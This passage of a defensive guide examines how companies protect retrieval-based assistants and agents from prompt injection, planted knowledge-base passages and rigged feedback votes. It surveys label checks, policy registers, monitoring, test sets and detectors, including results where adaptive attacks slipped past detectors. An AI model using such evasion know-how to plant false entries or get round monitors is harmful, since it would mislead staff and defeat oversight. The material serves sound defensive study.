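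| Plain agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The label checks stopped every attack, even for the plain agent, but they also reduced the number of tasks completed. Hiding the text recovered only part of that loss. Averaged over the four groups, the unprotected agent completed 84% of the tasks, compared with 42% for the plain agent with checks and 50% for FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, but it seems large for GPT-4o. With OpenAI's stronger model o1, FIDES's lead over the plain agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, because o1 was better at working with hidden text. Newer models may reduce the loss further.

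Some of the loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule is meant to prevent.

The zero in the attack column depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of the attacks it will face, and if it labels its wiki as trusted while contractors can edit it, the software will trust whatever they write there. Costa and colleagues note that an email could still cause the second model to write an empty or misleading summary.

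### CaMeL and later designs

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others published in 2025, uses a similar separation. One model writes a short program for the task, another reads the untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such agents, CaMeL's labels record which sources influenced a value and who may read it. A company could therefore block a payment whose amount came partly from a ticket but allow one whose amount came only from the finance system. CaMeL's programs are written in a reduced form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises this choice because some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

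*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a newer design, ELBA, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. ELBA lets the model that reads untrusted text use tools, but restricts which ones it can use after it has read the text. With every language model tested, both designs resisted all 105 attacks, even with the label checks switched off. The result supports separating the two models, but these attacks are now too weak to show what the label checks add. An attacker who adapts to the defence would be a harder test, as the experiments on invented approvals showed.

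The main practical difficulty is that labels spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how every piece of data can end up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. After an agent has read one ticket, its notes, its draft reply and its next search may all count as untrusted. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that FIDES found an influence in 94 of 140 cases where there was none, and missed 23 of 40 cases where outside text affected an action only indirectly, by changing which step the agent took. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such indirect influence.

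*Sightline* (2026) tries to reduce the excess labels by estimating which inputs affected each tool call and dropping the labels of the others. With a rule like the one in FIDES, none of 34 attack calls got through. This is encouraging, but so small a sample is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. Relying on estimates also loses some of the certainty that makes information-flow control attractive, because a wrong estimate can remove a label that should have stayed.

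Labels also have to persist after a run ends. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, so an assistant that saves a false correction today can read it tomorrow with no sign that it came from an untrusted source. A company that combines stored corrections with label checks needs to save the label with the text and sign the label, so that someone who can edit the store can't just change "untrusted" to "trusted".

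### A refund limit with an owner

Most of the earlier attacks in the refund example succeed because the limit is just a sentence in a document, and any other document can state a different limit. The company can instead keep its important rules in a small register. The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry for the refund limit |
|---|---|
| Subject | Largest refund without a manager's signature |
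| Value | €200 |
| Applies to | All customers without a separate contract; not gift cards |
| Owner | The head of customer accounts in the finance department, with a named deputy |
| Version | 7, in force since 1 March 2026 |
| Expiry date | 28 February 2027, unless the owner renews it |
| Approved text | Hash of the policy page, signed by the owner |

When a question concerns the refund limit, the software gives the model the answer from this entry as the current rule. The search can still find tickets and chat messages, but the model may use them only as background, for instance to explain how a customer's case arose. When sources conflict, the software should apply a fixed rule itself rather than let the model choose, because a passage's persuasive wording could affect the model's choice.

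| What the software finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A note, ticket or correction states €2,000 | Answers €200, cites version 7 and sends the conflicting text to the owner |
| The policy page no longer matches its approved hash | Answers from version 7 and alerts the owner to the change |
| Version 7 has expired and the owner has not renewed it | Gives €200 as the last approved limit, with a warning, and blocks automatic refunds |
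| Two approved versions are in force with different limits | Shows the employee both, asks the owner to decide and applies the lower limit to automatic refunds |
| A ticket claims that a manager has approved a larger refund | Looks for the signature in the finance system and ignores the claim if there is none |

Under these rules, a CorruptRAG passage loses its main advantage. It can still call the €200 limit outdated, but the system uses the version number and dates to decide which limit is current, and the attacker can't change those by adding a document. The false correction from the hijacked employee account goes to the owner instead of being given to colleagues as an answer.

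The expiry date also keeps the assistant from relying on old policies that nobody deleted. But the assistant becomes less useful whenever an owner forgets to renew a document, so the software should send a reminder well before the date.

The rules can delay legitimate changes too. If the company raises the limit to €300 and announces it by email on Monday, the assistant will keep answering €200 until the owner approves version 8. An employee who has read the email will think the assistant is wrong and may well submit a correction. That correction is useful because the owner learns from it that the register is out of date.

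An attacker who takes over the owner's account can still publish a €2,000 limit with a valid signature. The company can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve any change that raises a payment limit, while letting the owner lower a limit without approval.

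## Whose feedback should count, and how much?

The refund register sends a colleague's correction to the owner, who has to spend time on it. A company could save that time by ignoring all feedback, but it would then keep errors that its users have already found.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much users' comments add to what a model can find by itself. In 1,000 cases from public chat records where a user had questioned an answer, a model revised the answer with and without the user's comment. The comment raised the share of revisions that dealt with the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

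This measure is biased in favour of feedback, because a revision based on a false comment would also have counted as a success. The model that judged the revisions also agreed only weakly with human annotators on these chats. A second test is more reliable because the researchers inserted errors into sound answers, for example by reversing cause and effect, and so knew that the feedback was true. The table shows how often the revision removed the error.

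| What the feedback contained | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives somewhat lower figures for the small model but a similar gain. A sentence with the right answer helped about three times as much as a thumbs-down alone. A company that wants useful feedback should therefore make the correction box at least as easy to find as the rating buttons.

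One expert's correction can also improve many entries. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases*, describe a system that the engineering company Bosch developed for a knowledge base of semiconductor tests. When an expert edits one description, a language model infers which term the expert has redefined, finds other entries that use it and proposes matching revisions. The expert then accepts or rejects them.

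The researchers simulated 240 edits to a public list of drugs, 160 of which should have spread to other entries. The model failed to spread one of these. For the other 159 it found every affected entry, 2,744 in total or about 17 per edit. But for six edits it also picked out unrelated drugs with similar names, such as isotretinoin for tretinoin, and it rewrote 115 descriptions that were already correct. The study shows that the method is feasible, but it didn't measure whether Bosch's own knowledge base became more accurate. The system would spread a false edit to about 17 entries as readily as a true one, so it matters who made the edit.

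### What a rating is evidence of

People who rate answers know some subjects better than others, and may benefit from a particular answer. A finance clerk's thumbs-down on an answer about the refund limit is fairly good evidence that the answer gives the wrong limit. A customer's thumbs-down on the same answer may only mean that the customer wanted a larger refund, although the customer is more likely to know whether the refund form works.

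Much feedback also concerns only the person who gives it. In the chats that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected, a model classified only 48% of the comments as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. In their example of a personal comment, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. If the software can't tell the two kinds of comment apart, it may apply one user's preference to everyone's answers.

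### One attacker among thirty honest users

Suppose the false entry "the limit is €2,000" is in the store, and the software keeps any entry with at least 50% approval. Of 30 honest users, six believe it and vote it up, and 24 vote it down. An attacker then tries to keep it from being removed.

| Situation | Up | Down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty honest users only | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| One account adds 40 up-votes | 46 | 24 | 66% |
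| The same account, limited to one vote | 7 | 24 | 23% |
| Twenty fake accounts with one vote each | 26 | 24 | 52% |

Limiting each account to one vote stops an attacker with one account but not one with twenty fake accounts. To reach 50% up-votes, the attacker needs as many accounts as the gap between honest down-votes and up-votes, which is 18 here. If only four employees had rated the entry, one up and three down, two accounts would be enough. This case is more likely because most company answers will get few ratings.

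*Chatbot Arena*, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes, has faced the same problem. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) calculates what an attack on it would cost:

cost = accounts needed × price per account + votes × cost per vote + preparation

The number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of votes divided by the votes allowed per account, rounded up. Without safeguards, the estimated cost of an attack was about $440, nearly all of it for software that recognises which model wrote an anonymous answer. In simulations based on past votes, moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Models with few votes were easier to move. Raising one near the bottom by four places took 381 false votes, compared with 3,127 for the fifth-placed model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by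 Vote Rigging* (2025) also found that hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank on a leaderboard with about 1.7 million genuine votes.

In the refund example, the attacker needs no such preparation, so the cost depends mainly on the price of 18 accounts, which is close to nothing if anyone can register with an email address. If the company accepts votes only from accounts in its staff directory, the attacker has to steal accounts or recruit colleagues.

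Verifying identity blocks votes from invented people, but a dishonest insider can still vote, and a vote from a stolen account looks like its owner's. Three stolen accounts would raise an entry's approval only from 20% to 27%, but they would tie the vote if the only other voters were three honest employees who had all voted against it. The votes would also be logged under the names of the accounts' owners, who may be victims. The *Chatbot Arena* study acknowledges that an attacker with enough money could hire real people to vote, which login checks wouldn't stop.

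Online shops and video sites have long faced such attacks. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), researchers have manipulated YouTube and Amazon in experiments, and Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported real attacks. The attackers' fake profiles usually rate ordinary items as well as the promoted one, so that they look like real customers.

### Robust averages and reputations

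A company can also change how it combines the votes. If nine employees report that a supplier delivers in 3 days and an attacker reports 300, the mean is 32.7 days but the median, the middle value, is still 3. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) develops a generalised median and a modified mean that limit any one contributor's effect on a score to a chosen amount. These methods suit reports on a scale. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the median is the majority's choice, so the twenty fake accounts would reverse the result.

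SAP's shared memory accepts one vote per memory from each identity, counted separately for people and their assistants, and uses an average designed for small numbers of votes. Dhanyamraju and Raghav give the formula as

B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

where *v* is the number of votes, *R* the share of up-votes, *C* the assumed approval before anyone votes and *m* the number of votes that this assumption is worth. With *C* = 0.5 and *m* = 10, which are invented values, two early up-votes from an attacker give a new entry 7/12, or 58%, instead of 100%. The assumption loses its effect as votes accumulate. SAP has not checked whether memories with higher scores actually help its developers more.

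Reputation weights give more influence to people whose earlier ratings proved right. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* applies a related idea from online learning, limiting each participant's influence and adapting the limit over time. The next table applies several rules to the refund example. The last two rows assume that the staff accounts are old enough to have full weight.

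| Rule | Approval with twenty fake accounts | Approval with three stolen staff accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | 52% | 27% |
| Verified staff only | 20% | 27% |
| SAP's formula with the values above | 52% | 33% |
| New accounts count for a tenth of a vote | 25% | 27% |
| The same, after the fake accounts have earned full weight | 52% | 27% |

As the last row shows, reputation weights may only delay a patient attacker, whose fake accounts can first earn weight by rating uncontroversial answers honestly. In the *Chatbot Arena* study, a detector that compared each voter with ordinary voters caught attackers who voted at random on the models they weren't promoting, but missed those whose votes on these models followed the public ranking.

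The weights also reduce the influence of honest newcomers, who may be the first to notice that a policy page makes no sense. IGERT, a US research-training programme, summarises a 2008 proof by Resnick and Sami that some such loss is unavoidable. Any recommender that withstands *n* fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log *n* of information from each genuine rater. The logarithm grows slowly, so withstanding 1,000 fake raters means discarding only about 2.3 times as much information as withstanding 20.

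### Agreement between unlike groups

The social network X uses a different test for Community Notes, which are corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the model behind it:

expected rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

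Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and the software estimates the other values from everyone's ratings. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness exceeds 0.4 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose the sales department has a leaning of +1 and finance has −1, both are average in generosity (0), and μ is 0.17, the value on X. If sales rates the €2,000 entry 1 and finance rates it 0, the ratings are fitted exactly by giving the entry a helpfulness of 0.33 and a leaning of 0.5, since 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1 for sales and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0 for finance. The entry fails both tests. In this simplified version, which leaves out the algorithm's penalty on large values, extra votes from sales change nothing as long as finance keeps voting against the entry.

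However, the method needs many ratings. When every simulated rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it missed 30% to 40%, even in a favourable case with honest raters. On X, 8.3% of submitted notes were published, after an average of 26 hours.

A small group of hostile raters could also keep helpful notes from being published. When about 12% of the simulated raters consistently voted against helpful notes, the algorithm published none of them. Hostile raters who targeted only notes with a particular leaning had to make up between 5% and about 20% of all raters to suppress those notes, depending on how divided the honest raters were.

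X's algorithm has a reputation filter that removes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the final decisions. The filter worked well against small groups of hostile raters but failed when they reached about 12%, because they had begun to change the final decisions it compared ratings against. A company that scores its raters by agreement with the majority could have the same problem.

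Truong and colleagues tested down-votes on good notes but not up-votes on false ones, so their results apply more directly to an attacker who wants to remove the correct €200 entry than to one who wants to promote a false €2,000 one. Agreement between two departments is weak evidence that an entry is correct if both remember last year's limit.

### A veto, a delay or a review

An expert with a veto can block a change no matter how many users support it. Williams and colleagues gave a language model a similar veto to filter users' feedback. They tried several versions of the filter, including a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and none was clearly best. In some settings, the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

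This is good evidence against relying on an automatic veto, but weak evidence about a finance manager who already knows the correct refund limit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found another reason to prefer a person. In real chats where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a judge model preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. With the inserted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. A model that filters corrections may therefore reject some that contain the information it lacks.

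The four semiconductor experts who tried Bosch's system found it time-consuming to review proposed changes one by one, and wanted to see more clearly what else a change would affect.

Without a delay before publication, colleagues can receive a false entry before anyone has voted it down. In *Collaborative Editable Model* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a system for financial news, snippets from users start with the highest possible score, and the software removes them when ratings push the score below 0.5. With the study's settings, a new snippet would need ten dislikes in a row to be removed, even if the software attributed every disliked answer to it alone. Removal this slow may be acceptable for news summaries but is risky for a payment limit. A delay helps only if somebody who knows the subject sees the entry while it waits, and none of these studies measured how many false entries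 a delay would stop.

The safest use of feedback is to trigger a review without changing any answer. The twenty fake accounts could then neither publish the €2,000 figure nor remove the €200 one. They could still waste the owner's time with false reports, so the software should combine all reports about one entry into a single case. It should also show the owner who sent them, because one reasoned correction from a finance clerk may be more useful than 40 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

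### A graded rule for changes

Reviewing every spelling correction would take up time that reviewers need for checking changes to payment limits. The following rule combines the evidence above with ordinary security practice, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Proposed change | Example | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Correct a misspelling or break up a long paragraph | Nobody in advance; the software logs the change and can undo it |
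| Fact | Change a delivery time or a contact person | The document's owner |
| Payments, access or safety | Raise the refund limit, change who may open customer records or alter a safety procedure | The owner and a second person with a separate account |

The software has to decide which row applies, because an attacker would describe the change from €200 to €2,000 as a corrected typing error. In the Bosch test, the model mistook only 1 of 160 changes in meaning for a change in wording, but nobody had tried to disguise them. Ordinary software should therefore send the owner any change that affects a number, date, name, link or a word such as "not" or "unless". When in doubt, it should apply the stricter row.

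Two approvals protect against one dishonest insider or one stolen account, but not against two colleagues who cooperate or an attacker who has stolen both accounts. The second approver also has to check the change against an independent record, such as the signed decision to raise the limit. As in the refund register, the owner can lower a payment limit without a second approval, so that it can be done quickly in an emergency.

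The amount of work depends on how many changes fall into each row. Suppose employees propose 200 changes a month, of which 120 concern wording, 70 facts and 10 payments, access or safety. If a factual change takes the owner 10 minutes and a change in the last row takes each of two people 20 minutes, the total is about 18 hours a month. These numbers are invented, and a company with many outdated documents could need far more time.

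True corrections will also be delayed. If an owner usually responds within two working days and the second person within one more, a wrong delivery time can stay in use for up to two working days and a wrong safety procedure for up to three. When a safety answer is disputed, the owner should be able to withdraw it at once and direct employees to a named colleague. Not every user should be able to do this, because an attacker could then remove a correct answer just by reporting it.

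## What would monitoring show during a poisoning attempt?

Approval rules don't stop every false change. An attacker who has stolen both approvers' accounts can still publish a €2,000 refund limit, and the software may misclassify a false fact as a change in wording and let it through. The company then depends on noticing the change.

Software can record evidence at every stage of the system, but almost every sign of an attack also has an innocent explanation. The table draws on the attacks described so far and on ordinary security practice.

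| Stage | What to log | What an attack may look like | Innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Author, channel, time, old and new text, amount of hidden text | An unusual author, a burst of edits or text that readers can't see | A new employee, a wiki reorganisation or a scanned PDF with an invisible text layer |
| Retrieval | Question, index version, retrieved passages and their scores | A new passage suddenly ranks first for many questions, or an approved page disappears from the results | The company has published a new policy or moved the old page |
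| Answer | Answer, cited passages, versions of the model and its instructions | A fact or its source changes, or the answer conflicts with an approved page | The owner has approved a new value, but the copy used for comparison is out of date |
| Feedback | Account and its age, question, rating, time | New accounts repeat the same prompts and give ratings that experts disagree with | Thirty recruits do the same exercise on a training course |
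| Action | Request, tool, data sent, destination, approval | A tool call or outside address has nothing to do with the request | The employee made a vague request, or a supplier has a new web address |

### New text and new search results

A new author or a burst of edits is weak evidence of poisoning, because companies regularly hire people and reorganise their wikis. Some of the most harmful changes involve neither. An employee who updates the policy page every month can change €200 to €2,000 in a single edit. If the log keeps the old and new text together, software can pick out changed amounts, dates and account numbers, whoever made the edit.

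Hidden text is stronger evidence, since authors rarely need to write sentences that readers can't see. Patil's RAGShield measures how much of a document disappears when the software removes hidden content:

hidden share = 1 − (length without hidden text / original length)

RAGShield flags a document if hidden text makes up more than 5% of it and blocks it above 20%. A hidden sentence of 120 characters makes up 12% of a 1,000-character ticket but only 0.4% of a 30,000-character manual. A company should also limit the total amount of hidden text, regardless of the document's length.

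RAGShield also flags a new document if too few existing ones resemble it, on the assumption that a real policy change appears in several places. This check would produce false alarms at a company that publishes each rule on only one page.

Checks like these compare new documents with old ones, so they work less well if some of the old ones are already false. In Patil's test, no attack succeeded when up to 2% of the existing collection was poisoned. The success rate was 5.7% when 5% was poisoned and levelled off at about 13%. A company that starts monitoring after an attack could treat the planted text as normal, so the owners should first check the most important pages by hand.

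At the retrieval stage, the software can count how often each new passage ranks first. A passage aimed at many questions will stand out in the total, but one aimed only at the refund limit won't, so the software should also count by subject. If a day-old ticket ranks above the policy page for 40 of 50 questions about refund limits, the owner should look at the ticket, even if employees asked 10,000 other questions that day.

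A passage that disappears can be just as revealing. If an attacker gets the system to delete the correct entry, that entry stops appearing in the log for questions it used to answer.

Comparing vector search with ordinary keyword search can provide another signal. When *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) combined the two, the success rate of attacks tuned only to vector search fell from 38% to 0% in 50 trials, though attacks tuned to both still succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. A company that runs both searches could log passages that rank first in one and far down in the other, but legitimate pages that use different words from the question would show the same pattern.

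### Changed answers, ratings and actions

An answer that conflicts with the refund register is the clearest sign of poisoning at the answer stage, because the owner has already approved the correct value. A change of source can give an earlier warning. If the assistant still correctly answers €200 but now cites a customer's ticket instead of the policy page, an unapproved passage has begun to influence the answer before any employee has received a wrong figure.

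A large number of similar prompts in the feedback may be a clearer sign of an attack than the ratings themselves. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* had to ask the model repeatedly to choose between the same two statements, which few honest users would do. To find ratings that experts would disagree with, a company can have owners rate a small sample of answers and compare their ratings with everyone else's. These will sometimes differ for innocent reasons, such as customers giving a thumbs-down to a correct answer that denies them a refund.

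At the action stage, the software should compare each tool call with what the employee asked for. If the employee asked for a summary and the agent sends an email, the software should raise an alert immediately. A payment of €2,000 after a request to process a refund is harder to detect, because the tool fits the request and only the amount is wrong. The software has to check that amount against the order and the register.

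Microsoft (2025) lists detection tools, user consent and blocking known methods of leaking data among its defences against indirect prompt injection. Blocking can also help with monitoring if the software records each blocked attempt and the text the agent had just read. Alerts should go to the security team as well as the employee, who may not know what a blocked image address means.

### Questions with known answers

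Most of these signals show that something has changed, but not whether an answer is now wrong. A known-answer test set, a fixed list of questions with verified answers, checks this directly. Software regularly asks the assistant these questions, for instance after every update to the search index, and compares its responses with the verified answers. For the refund limit, the expected response would be €200, with the policy page as its source.

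A randomly chosen test set will probably miss a targeted attack. Suppose the knowledge base covers 5,000 topics and the company writes tests for 200 of them. An attack on one topic then has a 200/5,000 = 4% chance of hitting a tested topic. Running the tests every hour instead of every day would reveal an attack on a tested topic sooner, but would not raise that 4% chance.

The company should therefore choose topics by the damage a wrong answer could do. If 150 of the 5,000 topics concern payments, access or safety, the company can test all 150 and use the remaining 50 tests for a random selection that changes every week. The changing selection is needed because an insider who knows the fixed list could pick a topic outside it.

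One question per topic isn't enough either. In the refund example, the planted note misled 54 of 100 employees who asked about the limit in their own words. A single test question would miss such an attack 46% of the time. Three differently worded questions would all miss it about 10% of the time (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46) if their results were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because similar questions tend to retrieve the same passages.

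The tests should also use accounts with different access rights, since a planted file may be visible only to the support team. A test account still can't reveal a false memory in one employee's personal assistant. The software should keep test conversations out of any learning process, or the assistant could store its own wrong answers.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) adds another kind of test question, the knowledge-gap canary, whose answer is verifiably absent from the knowledge base. The assistant should decline to answer. The study counts any answer as a fault, even a true one, because it must have come from the model's own memory. The study used 18 canaries and asked each one three times.

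A company could also watch for poisoning with canaries, which are questions the assistant shouldn't be able to answer. If the assistant suddenly gives a refund limit for a branch that doesn't exist, either the model has started to guess or someone has added text about that branch.

### Scoring the tests

Software can easily check whether an answer contains "€2,000", but that check would also flag "The limit is €200, and the ticket that mentions €2,000 is wrong", which is a good response to the attack.

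Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested the TrustRAG defence on 100 questions from the HotpotQA collection, with one planted passage per question. TrustRAG reduced the number of responses that endorsed the attacker's false answer from 35 to 11, as judged by a language model. Counting every response that contained the false answer did not show this improvement, because the total was 60 both with and without the defence.

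The researchers also reviewed the 20 responses in which the false answer appeared only when TrustRAG was on. Only 6 endorsed it, while the other 14 mentioned it but questioned or rejected the planted evidence. The judge model also has limits, as it was undecided about 9 responses without TrustRAG and 10 with it.

A company should therefore record separately which value the assistant gives and whether any other value appears. In the example above, the assistant passes the test, but somebody should still look at the ticket because of the mention of €2,000.

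The company should also run the tests after it changes the assistant itself. As a simple defence, Dahal and Xiong added an instruction telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence. The share of responses that endorsed the false answer on HotpotQA rose from 35% to 61%. A developer who added such an instruction without testing it could make the assistant easier to mislead.

A general benchmark can't replace this test set. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of 1,000 general questions correctly. If an attack makes one correct answer wrong, the score falls by 0.1 percentage points, but the statistical uncertainty with 1,000 questions is about one point. Most public benchmarks would contain no question about the company's refund limit, so a false limit wouldn't change the score at all. The false claims in *LLM Hypnosis* left the model's general-knowledge score almost unchanged.

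### Detectors that examine the text

A company can't write test questions for every passage, so researchers have tried to recognise planted text automatically. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text's wording improbable. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, calculate the score for a text of *n* words like this:

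score = −(1/n) × [ log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + … + log p(word n) ]

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1/2, the score is 0.69, and if every probability is 1/20, it is 3.0. Random strings of characters therefore get high scores. A fluent sentence with the wrong refund limit does not, because "€2,000" is about as probable as "€200".

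Cheng and colleagues' own filter, RAGuard, splits each text in two and flags it if the halves have very different scores or if either score is high. It also flags texts that are unusually similar to the question. The researchers set the thresholds from a random sample of 1,000 texts in the knowledge base.

The next table shows their results on Natural Questions for the PoisonedRAG attack, with five planted passages per question.

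| Detector | Planted passages caught | Honest passages flagged during the attack | Honest passages flagged without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 59.3% | 69.7% | 19.7% |
| Perplexity of shorter sections | 70.8% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| TrustRAG | 94.1% | 55.2% | 20.5% |
| RAGuard | 96.2% | 2.8% | 4.3% |

TrustRAG caught nearly as many planted passages as RAGuard but also flagged more than half of the legitimate ones. The paper's "detection accuracy" figures on this attack equal the share of planted passages caught, so they don't reflect these false alarms.

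RAGuard's results are good, but they come from tests against PoisonedRAG, whose passages have the two-part structure that the filter checks for. In a company, the similarity check could also flag a genuine help page if it begins with the exact question that employees ask.

A different system with the same name did much worse at recognising planted passages from their text alone. *RAGuard* (2026) trained a classifier on pairs of genuine and planted documents. On Natural Questions, about 85% of the documents it flagged were planted, but it found only about 23% of the planted ones. Many of those it missed were subtle rewrites of genuine documents.

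### Detectors that look inside the model

Some detectors examine what happens inside the model as it reads the passages. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which calculates how strongly each word pushes the model towards starting an answer. It raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in several passages. These words are often the attacker's false answer, so an investigator can search for them.

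With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88.1% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean questions. Stricter settings lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.7%. However, the rate rose to 39.2% on a set of only 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the same correct answer. A question about the refund limit could be a case like this if the policy page, a help article and a training slide all gave the limit as €200.

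TRACE depends on repetition, and Chen and colleagues state that attacks with a single planted document fall outside its tested scope. Dahal and Xiong found the opposite weakness in a detector based on retrieval scores. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% on clean questions, it caught 59 of 60 responses containing the attacker's answer when one of the five retrieved passages was planted, but none when all five were. This is probably because a single planted passage has an unusual score compared with the others, while five planted passages have similar scores and there are no genuine ones to compare them with.

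Other methods use the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word) or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). RevPRAG, which Xue Tan and others published in 2025, looks for abnormal activations. These methods require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model from a provider usually can't use them.

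### Attackers who adapt, and ordinary user comments

Detection rates measured against a fixed attack are a poor guide to how a detector will perform against an attacker who knows how it works. The layered defence in *TriShieldRAG* screens documents, ranks them by trust and compares the answers of three language models. It reduced the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. When the attacker adapted the documents to get past the screening, the success rate was 62%, slightly higher than the 56% without any defence.

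The three models didn't provide much independent protection because they all read the same passages. In one test their agreement reached 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement, while the attack succeeded almost every time. A monitoring screen showing only how often the models agreed would have looked reassuring.

Other teams report better results. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tested an attention-based filter against attacks adapted to evade it, which succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. The researchers favoured questions on which earlier attacks had worked, so attacks may succeed less often on ordinary questions. The attacks also took a lot of computing time, though that might not deter someone who needs only one large refund.

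*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports that its filter, RAGDefender, remained substantially resilient when attackers knew how it worked and varied their wording. But in Patil's comparison, 7.5% to 12.5% of attacks succeeded against a simulated RAGDefender, and 8% to 13% succeeded with no defence. Both teams were promoting their own systems, so companies should test a detector on their own documents before relying on it. *TriShieldRAG* is more convincing on this point because it reports a result that counts against its own design.

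Simple detectors did especially badly on pages that users write. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech inserted false recommendations into the search results that research agents received, then compared 300 altered snippets with 300 ordinary ones. The altered snippets had lower perplexity on average, because a language model writes more smoothly than most people who post on Reddit. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore have removed mainly genuine comments.

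Three perplexity-based methods detected altered snippets with an AUROC of 0.615 to 0.675. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen altered snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. To get even these results, the company would have to treat fluent text as suspicious, which would count against customers who write well or use a writing assistant.

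The researchers also compared the agents' finished reports. A report with the false recommendation was very similar to the clean report on the same question, with an average score of 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the system. Clean reports on different questions within one topic scored 0.72 to 0.80. Comparing several clean reports on the same question would have been a stricter test, but a similarity score would still be a poor way to notice one false sentence in a long report.

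A language model could screen each snippet instead. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only user-written pages, and by 33% to 61% if it covered every page. They did not measure how many altered snippets it would catch.

### Ten planted passages among 100,000

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when planted text is rare. Suppose 100,000 new passages enter the knowledge base in a month, and 10 of them are planted. A detector catches 95% of planted passages and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones:

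real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000

The company gets about 2,009 alarms, of which about 10, or 0.5%, are for planted passages and the rest are for honest ones. Checking every alarm at three minutes each would take about 100 hours. Reviewers who see so many false alarms might start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem and recommend TRACE only as a first screening step. The problem also makes the 85% precision of the *RAGuard* classifier misleading. The test contained equal numbers of genuine and planted documents, which implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine ones. In the example here, it would find two or three planted passages and wrongly flag about 4,000 genuine ones.

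The company can improve the ratio by requiring a second signal or examining fewer passages. Suppose the second signal is that the passage also outranks an approved page, as 80% of the planted passages and 5% of the honest ones do. Suppose also that only 2,000 of the 100,000 passages concern payments, access or safety, including 8 of the 10 planted ones. These numbers are invented too.

| Method | Planted passages found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
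|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all passages | 9.5 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Two signals, all passages | 7.6 | 100 | 7% |
| One detector, 2,000 important passages | 7.6 | 40 | 16% |
| Two signals, 2,000 important passages | 6.1 | 2 | 75% |

With both improvements, the reviewers get about eight alarms a month and can investigate each one properly. But the company misses about four of the ten planted passages, two of them because they concern less important subjects.

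The calculation assumes that the two signals' errors are independent. If both react to passages that closely resemble the question, they will often flag the same legitimate help pages. If the second signal confirmed half of the first detector's false alarms instead of 5%, the second row would have 1,000 false alarms, and less than 1% of its alarms would be real. A better pair would use different kinds of evidence, such as the wording of a passage and the identity of its author.

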